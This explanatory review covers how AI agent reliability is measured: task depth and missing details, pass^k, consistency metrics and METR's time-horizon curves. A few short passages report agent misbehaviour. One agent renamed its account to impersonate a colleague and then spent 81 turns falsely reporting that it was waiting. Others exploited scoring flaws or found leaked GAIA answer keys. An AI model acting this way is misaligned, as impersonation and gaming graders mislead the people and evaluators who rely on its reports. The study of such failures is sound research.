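# Measuring how the reliability of AI agents falls as tasks grow longer and less clear

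## What is measured when a task gets harder for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a database search or a shell command. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then produces its next action, until the task ends. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, reports that most scaffolds follow ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model cycles through reasoning, action and observation.

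Agents tend to succeed less often and less reliably when a task takes longer, when later actions depend on earlier results, or when the instruction omits something. Researchers measure this decline by comparing success on easier and harder tasks. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing what made the harder tasks hard and what counted as success.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that she wants to return a water bottle and have the money back on her card. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop for requests of this kind, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, fifteen tools and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer. In such a shop a good run might go like this:

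1. The agent looks up the customer's email address and gets her customer number.
2. With that number it fetches her account, which lists her orders and cards.
3. It fetches the order and finds the bottle's item number and the status "delivered".
4. The policy allows returns of delivered orders once the customer has confirmed, so the agent writes to her and asks.
5. She agrees, and the agent calls the return tool with the order, item and card numbers.

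Each of the five lines is a step, meaning one pass through the loop. The fourth is only a message. The others each contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The agent needed no call to check the refund rule because the policy is in its prompt. If the shop kept its policy in a searchable file, the check would add one call. Some scaffolds also let the model put many commands in a single reply, so the number of steps and the number of tool calls can differ widely.

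A run is one attempt at the task, from the first message to the final state. Yao and colleagues count a run as successful if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contained whatever the customer needed to know. The agent can look things up any number of times within a limit of 30 actions. The rule is fast and objective, but it counts some bad runs as successes. An agent that skipped step 4 would break the policy but leave the same database.

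### Three ways to make it harder

In a slightly larger request, a customer lists five order numbers and wants a refund on the oldest one. The agent needs to make five lookups and issue one refund. If the scaffold allows several calls in one reply, the agent can send all the lookups together and finish the job in two rounds. One can change this task in three ways.

| Version of the task | Tool calls needed | Rounds that must happen in order | Details missing |
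|---|---|---|---|
| Five order numbers listed | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| More work: ten order numbers listed | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Longer chain: one order number given, and each order's record names only the order it replaced, back to the fifth | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Missing detail: five order numbers listed, two cards on file, no word on which to refund | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In the chain, the agent must read the second result before it can write the third lookup, and misreading a number there makes everything after it wrong. The last version uses the same calls as the first, but the agent has read nothing that identifies the right card. Yao and colleagues had this problem when writing their tasks. If an instruction did not specify the payment method, different runs could leave the database in different states, so they rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was possible.

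In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) define the first two directions exactly for tasks in a computer terminal. The work of a task is the smallest number of operations that completes it when the state of the environment is known in advance. Its depth is the smallest number of turns needed when the agent must read the output of one turn before choosing the commands of the next. They estimate work by the number of lines in a reference solution. To estimate depth, they tell the agent the maximum number of turns it has, using limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 80, and record the smallest limit at which either of two models passes.

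Many supposedly long tasks were shallow. Of 296 machine-generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% took no more than three turns. The original paper for one of these datasets reported an average of 16.3 turns, but the median depth was 1, meaning that in a typical task a model could write every command at the outset without reading any output. In two sets of human-curated tasks, those high in both work and depth were clearly harder for other models, while those high in only one were no harder than those low in both.

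Benchmark builders rarely change only one of these quantities. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks either by joining several independent ones (breadth extension) or by adding necessary steps to a single task (depth extension). Depth extension lengthens the chain but also adds operations. Separating the two effects requires a pair of tasks with equal work but different depth, like those in the first and third rows of the table.

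Missing information is easier to isolate, since an experimenter can edit the instruction without changing the environment or the grading. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with tool-use tasks from an existing benchmark. In at least one of three runs, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of tasks with full instructions, 60.5% with one piece of information removed, and 38.7% with two removed. The baseline is 100% because the study kept only tasks that this model and two others could already do. It also chose half of the edited versions because agents had failed them in every trial. The results therefore show that missing information can greatly reduce success on an otherwise unchanged task, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

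### The degradation curve

For some years, the standard result of an agent benchmark was a single number, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completed. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, this share rose from about 14% when the benchmark was introduced to 61.7% some eighteen months later, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this practice because an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) then plotted success against the time that skilled people need for each task.

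A degradation curve plots a measure of success on the vertical axis against a measure of difficulty on the horizontal axis. Its shape depends on choices the experimenter makes before running any agent.

The rule for counting success can greatly affect how steeply measured reliability falls as tasks grow longer. Suppose an agent handles each refund correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others. With five refunds to make, it still gets 90% of them right on average, but it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, its score falls as refunds are added, even though it is no worse at any single refund. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that guide a simulated person through household and workplace tasks. On planning tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 met every objective in 25% of cases, while the average share of objectives met was 45.6%.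 The choice of rule can also change how models rank. Over all tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on full completion but lower on the average share.

The measured fall in reliability also depends on what the grader checks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services. A run passed only if it left the service in the right state and returned a correct answer form. Excluding some chains with suspect instructions, success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of 20. But of the 219 failed runs on those long chains, 169 had passed every check on the state and failed only on the form. If only the state had counted, about 94% of the long runs would have passed, and the fall would have been at most six points instead of nearly nineteen. Two of the nine simulated services account for almost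 all of the form-only failures, so the pattern may not be general. Neither rule is wrong. Issuing a refund but telling the customer the wrong amount is bad service, but it is a different failure from not issuing the refund.

Researchers also have to choose between sampling tasks and generating them. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software and research tasks, most of them from existing collections, and a curve over such a sample gives some evidence about similar work. A generator builds tasks from parts, so the experimenter can set the number of parts, but the tasks are somewhat less realistic.

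### Human time, steps and running time

When reliability is plotted against task length, "length" can mean at least three things. One is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect it, but the choice of person does. On a small set of Kwa and colleagues' own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

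The number of steps can mean the steps a task requires or the steps a given agent took, and the two differ when things go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *InteractiveWorld*) describe an agent that had to get the location of some code from a colleague over a company chat. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The log records 98 actions by the agent but only two changes to anything outside it. They note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The labels on generated tasks can also overstate how many steps an agent takes. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains of Wan and colleagues used a median of only 14 tool calls.

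Running time, the minutes an agent spends working, is an even weaker measure of the task. On a set of 105 terminal tasks built by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol ran for about 6 minutes per attempt and passed 44% of the time, while MiMo-V2.6-Flash ran for about 40 minutes and passed 30% of the time. For a degradation curve, it is safer to use a quantity that doesn't depend on the agents being tested, such as the time a human takes or the number of steps in a reference solution.

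### Comparing different tasks and changing one task

Even when task length is measured well, a lower success rate on longer tasks does not show that length caused the failures. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, groups tasks by the number of steps that human annotators judged necessary. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of the tasks with up to five steps, 31.4% of those with six to ten, and 14.1% of those with more than ten. The paper concludes that longer interaction reduces reliability, but the groups contain different tasks, and GPT-5 may have failed more of the longer ones because they involved less familiar apps or harder decisions.

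*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) generated 2,285 telephone-support tasks from small building blocks and tested agents on 114 of them. Success fell as the number of subtasks grew, but the type of problem also changed. All ten tasks with eight or nine subtasks concern picture messages, the type of problem with the most demanding procedure, and no task about simple loss of service has more than five subtasks. Among the longest tasks, the effect of the number of subtasks therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the type of problem. Generating tasks from building blocks does not by itself prevent this overlap.

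Plotting success against the length of the agent's own runs confounds length with difficulty, because hard tasks lead to longer runs whether or not length itself does any harm. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 19 coding agents and finds that failed runs are longer than successful ones across different tasks, but shorter among runs of the same task, where difficulty is held constant.

A sample of different tasks is still useful for predicting how an agent will do on the next task of a similar kind. The time a task takes humans can predict an agent's success well even if it doesn't cause it. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success. They also report that tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, and that models do worse on the messier ones.

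To find out what causes the failures, one has to change one part of a task and keep the rest the same. For example, the shop, tools and customer could stay the same while the number of orders rises from five to ten, or while the card is named and then not named. This is hard to do. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models, all small or by now old, identical sequences of operations with either the full history of the run or a shortened one. The number of steps was equal, so only the amount of text should have differed. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history and by 0.44 with the full one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed the model's record of its own earlier reasoning, as Mittal acknowledges, so the comparison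 does not isolate the effect of text length.

The chains of Wan and colleagues come closer to the ideal because each grows inside one simulated service, with the same tools and difficulty labels. The final subtask and the state built up before it still change with length. The wording changes too, because one compressed instruction has to cover the whole chain. No model ever passed in 18 of the 226 combinations of service and length, and in all 18 the grader checked intermediate steps that the instruction did not mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the wording or the difficulty explains these failures. If it was the wording, lengthening the chain also removed detail from the instruction, and the curve mixes two of the three kinds of difficulty. Success at 20 subtasks is 74% without these chains and 61% with them. However, excluding tasks because every model failed them raises measured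 success on long chains, whatever the reason for the failures.

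## Reliability over repeated runs of the same task

An agent that receives the same refund request twice may complete it once and fail once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a simulated customer may phrase the request differently each time. A single run per task cannot show this variation, so researchers run each task several times and combine the results.

### All k runs, or at least one

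Let p be the probability that one run of a task succeeds. If runs are independent, the probability that k runs all succeed, called pass^k, is p^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, unless p is 0 or 1. A benchmark reports the average of either measure over its tasks.

Pass@k and pass^k suit different kinds of work. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one attempt that works. They proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again.

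Because p is unknown, a researcher runs the task n times and counts c successes. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4. Of the 70 possible groups of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

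Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With six successes in eight runs, this method gives (6/8)^4, or 32%. It in effect draws four runs with replacement, so it can count one successful run several times. The error is large when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the estimate averages about 11% over many sets of eight runs, while the true pass^4 is 6%.

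The correct estimator is right on average but can be far off for any one task. If a task's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^4 is 32%, and Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points for an estimate from eight runs. Eight runs therefore give little information about a single task's pass^4, but such estimates become useful when averaged over a hundred tasks.

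### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed in half of all runs if agent A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 50% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 6% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 94% | 50% |

An online shop that leaves its agent unattended would do better with B, because the shop can learn which requests B fails and pass those to its staff. A may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday. A programmer with a good set of tests would prefer A, because a few retries nearly always produce a working program.

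Pass^4 measures how often an agent succeeds on all four runs of the same task, not how likely it is to satisfy the next four customers. If those customers' requests are drawn at random from a large set of tasks, either agent has about a 6% chance of satisfying all four. B has an advantage only when the same task comes up repeatedly, or when the shop can use B's record to decide which tasks to give it.

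### Why the average cannot simply be raised to a power

For Agent A, pass^4 equals the single-run success rate to the fourth power only because all tasks are equally hard for it. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, which to the fourth power is 1.5%, but its actual pass^4 is about 10%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. When tasks differ in difficulty, this gives a higher figure than raising the average success rate to the kth power, though never higher than that average.

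In the original τ-bench results from 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks in a single run, the best of the twelve models tested, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all 115 tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o could complete some tasks almost every time, but the share of such tasks was less than half its single-run score.

Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and the simulated customer's to one. Part of the inconsistency therefore probably came from differences in how the customer worded the request. They also read 40 failed runs and traced four to mistakes in their own instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it made a wrong decision, often about the shop's rules, and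 in 19% it handled only part of a request.

Scores have risen much higher since. According to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), the best published result on the retail tasks by August 2026 was 91.9%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The list gives only single-run scores. With an average of 91.9%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 91.9%, if the agent always fails the same few tasks and passes the rest. A shop would want to know the actual pass^8 when deciding whether to let the agent work alone.

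Some later benchmarks publish both the single-run success rate and pass^k. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 67% of single runs and has a pass^3 of 58%, while GPT-5.2 scores 68% and 53%. The two measures rank the models differently, though the one-point difference in single runs may well be noise. Cubing the single-run rate gives about 30% for both models, far below the measured pass^3. Opus 4.6's pass^3 ranges from 80% on the base tasks to 46% on those that require the agent to resolve an ambiguity. Both models have since had successors.

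A higher average success rate can mean that an agent solves new tasks or that it repeats its old successes more often. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two for Qwen-3.8-27b, a fairly small open model, before and after reinforcement learning. They used Thinkingbox, a benchmark of about 500 business tasks in five areas, including booking and retail. Training raised the average from about 52% to 61%. Pass^k also rose, but pass@5 did not change significantly and pass@20 stayed almost the same. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from tasks that the model could already solve some of the time.

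Success rates fell on many tasks despite that average gain. In banking support, the area with the largest improvement, they rose on 69 of 104 tasks and fell on 28, although only 46 of these changes were larger than a 95% margin of error. Pass^k can hide such losses as easily as the single-run average can. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) raises this objection and instead compares agents with paired tests, which look for improvements and regressions on each task.

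### Agreement between runs

Repeated runs of a task tend to agree more than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks from METR, the research nonprofit that produced Kwa and colleagues' study of task length. For 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome, while a standard statistical model of the data predicted about 60%.

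The prediction assumes that runs are independent and that a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person. The second assumption is probably the one that fails. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, and each task gets six runs. If the tasks were equally hard for the agent, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of them. If the agent had a 95% chance on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, all six would match on about 74%, even with independent runs. The high agreement in METR's data therefore suggests that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model, and that many are either nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures.

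Getting the same result in every run does not show that an agent will always get that result. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will succeed in all of eight runs 43% of the time. The usual formula for the margin of error does not reflect this uncertainty, because it gives a margin of zero whenever all runs agree.

Agreement between runs of the same task also limits what a researcher can learn by adding more runs. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model gives less weight to each run when a task has many, since the later ones are largely redundant. Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of a benchmark's average into two parts. One comes from chance within each task and shrinks with more runs, while the other comes from differences between tasks and shrinks only with more tasks. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating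 the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have misleadingly reduced it to 2.5 points. This matters for degradation curves, where the group of longest tasks is often small. Running those few tasks more often improves the estimate of pass^k on them, but hardly improves the estimate of how the agent would do on other long tasks.

Repeated runs can be compared by the agent's actions as well as by their outcomes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared the tool calls in 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Models were right 90.2% of the time when the structure of their tool calls stayed much the same from run to run, and 61.2% of the time when it varied more. Variation in the calls' arguments was not significantly related to success. The paper proposes monitoring structural consistency to flag likely errors without an answer key. That may work in practice, but the relation need not be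 causal. An easy lookup has one obvious sequence of calls and is also easy to get right. The 19 tasks also included deliberately ambiguous requests, which make both varied behaviour and mistakes more likely.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that counting successes, even over repeated runs, captures only part of what engineers mean by reliability. They surveyed practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and derived four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics.

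| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of one task end the same way; use the same mix of actions; take them in the same order; and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail; when data formats and tool interfaces change; and when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration); whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination); and the Brier score, which combines both |
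| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule; and how serious the violations are when it does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because a rare but catastrophic action would barely change the average.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, altered formats and simulated faults, and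 asked the agents after each run how confident they were.

Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over these two years while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, so an agent's confidence might roughly match its overall success rate without distinguishing its successes from its failures.

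Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but they differed more in how they handled reworded instructions. The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect a mild test. The test injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the program around the tool then retries the call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. Under that code, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

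Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the study, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These figures suggest that the conclusion "reliability lags" needs some qualification, since the six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. The increase in reliability comes mainly from predictability, which is 0.43 for the least accurate agent and 0.81 for the most accurate. Consistency hardly differs between those two agents, at 0.72 and 0.77. Robustness is at least 0.84 for every agent, so it had little room to rise.

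The latest additions to the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 is more reliable. As of late November 2026, the tracker included no model released after May, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the strongest current agents. Its current figures are not comparable with those in early versions of the study, because Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected one metric and blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies of the answer key on public websites.

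### Hard tasks can fail very consistently

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from those that take one or two steps to those that take six or more. Accuracy fell with each level. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, agreement between runs on the outcome either rose or fell steadily from the easy level to the hard one, so it was not lowest at the middle level, even though success is most uncertain there. They think agreement rose for some models because those models failed the hard questions nearly every time.

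Their formula for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. If an agent's success rate dropped from 50% on short tasks to 5% on long ones, its outcome consistency would rise from 0 to 0.81, while its pass^4 would fall from 6% to nearly 0.

Other measures mostly changed with difficulty as expected. Most models varied more in cost and effort between runs on hard questions, and the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on those questions. Calibration and discrimination became modestly worse, though not for every model. Sensitivity to faults and changed formats was not clearly related to difficulty. Because GAIA's levels contain different questions, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the extra steps.

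### Should consistency have its own score?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability does not make reliability redundant as a measure. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that no current agent is close to that on realistic work. Below 100%, two agents can have the same accuracy and fail in quite different ways, as A and B do above. Developers can study a fixed set of failures and put guardrails around it, which is much harder when the failures change from run to run.

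This is a good reason to measure consistency, but outcome consistency still depends on accuracy. The score equals one minus four times the difference between pass^1 and pass^2. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets 0.64, and one with a 50% chance gets 0, though both are equally predictable in the sense that each has the same risk of failure on every task. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, mostly because it nearly always fails. When such an agent improves and starts to succeed on a task, its consistency on that task drops for a while unless it goes straight from never succeeding to always succeeding. This may explain some of the stagnation that Rabanser and colleagues report.

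The score also depends on the number of runs. An early version of the formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. The new version describes the observed runs and does not estimate the agent's underlying behaviour. With five runs per task, an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

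Outcome consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy, and a higher value is not always better, because an agent can raise it by failing more regularly. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, but it mixes ability with repeatability, so a low value doesn't show which is lacking. A user can learn most of what they would want to know from the single-run success rate and pass^k together, which show how often the agent succeeds and how much of that success it can repeat.

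Whether agents should also take the same path each time depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues note that varied action sequences complicate audits, but that an agent that can try several routes may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving out the metric for path consistency where flexibility is welcome. In the refund example, a customer would not care whether the agent looked up the order or the payment card first.

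## Task length in human time and the time horizon

Repeated runs measure how dependable an agent is on one task. Plotting success against task length also requires a common scale for very different tasks. METR uses human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. METR then uses an agent's successes and failures along this scale to compute the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's plot of these horizons against models' release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law.

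### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first needs tasks of many lengths. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used 97 software tasks, each taking people between one minute and 30 hours, from a collection called HCAST, and seven machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. They added 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one of the shortest, the agent picks out the shell script among four file names. In a task of about an hour, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

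Researchers then time people doing the tasks. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without timings, researchers estimated how long a person would need.

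Each agent attempts each task about eight times, although METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six attempts. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. METR also checks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescores them where necessary.

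Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. It gives similar tasks less weight, so that a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples its data, first by task family, then by task, then by run, and refits the curve each time. The resulting margin of error mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite.

### The logistic curve

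The curve gives the probability of success, S, for a task of human time t:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the human time t at which the success fraction S is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^b, so the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. METR estimates h and b for each agent by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

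For an agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.8, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.8, or about 0.57.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 11 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 16 hours | 10% |

The horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). For 80%, this is 60 × 0.25^1.25, or about 11 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, and this ratio depends only on b. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and does not measure the 80% horizon separately. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, therefore warns that an agent's 80% horizon can shorten when the agent gets better at hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the curve.

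For a success rate of 99%, the formula gives a horizon of 12 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Kwa estimates that each range of lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would stay below 99% at every length.

The curve averages over tasks, so a 50% success rate at one hour doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on each one-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

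A good fit doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same way and gave similar horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) interprets exponential decay as a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, but the horizon doesn't depend on that interpretation.

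### Horizons from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over those years the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

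The suite had few tasks long enough to test newer models. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for that year's models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved the runs to different software, which affected the estimates much less than the task changes did. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but some changed a lot.

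| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, original suite (95% interval) | 50% horizon in minutes, Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because the horizon estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold under the original 207-day trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the speed of the trend depends partly on the choice of tasks, even when most of them stay the same.

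The gap between 50% and 80% horizons also varies between models. The figures below are METR's. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) cites those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 follow from the results in a METR research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
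|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 10 |

The rows come from slightly different versions of the method. Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve somewhat too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figures predate the correction.

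In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that the suite could not measure reliably above 16 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

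METR published results on new, harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. The article reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential. Because the tasks have changed, horizons from the update are not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

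### How much the shape of the curve matters

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers per agent, so results on very short tasks influence the estimate for long ones. Barry shows that this effect can be large. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that a person finishes in seconds or minutes, where the curve predicts almost certain success. These failures make the fitted curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon because the suite has too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

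Barry tested the measure by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task. Such a fall is a serious defect in a measure of capability, although only Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite, showed a large one.

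Barry then fitted other curves to the same data, including a logistic curve with one common slope for all models, a curve capped at 99.5% success, a Weibull survival curve, and methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than METR's usual fit.

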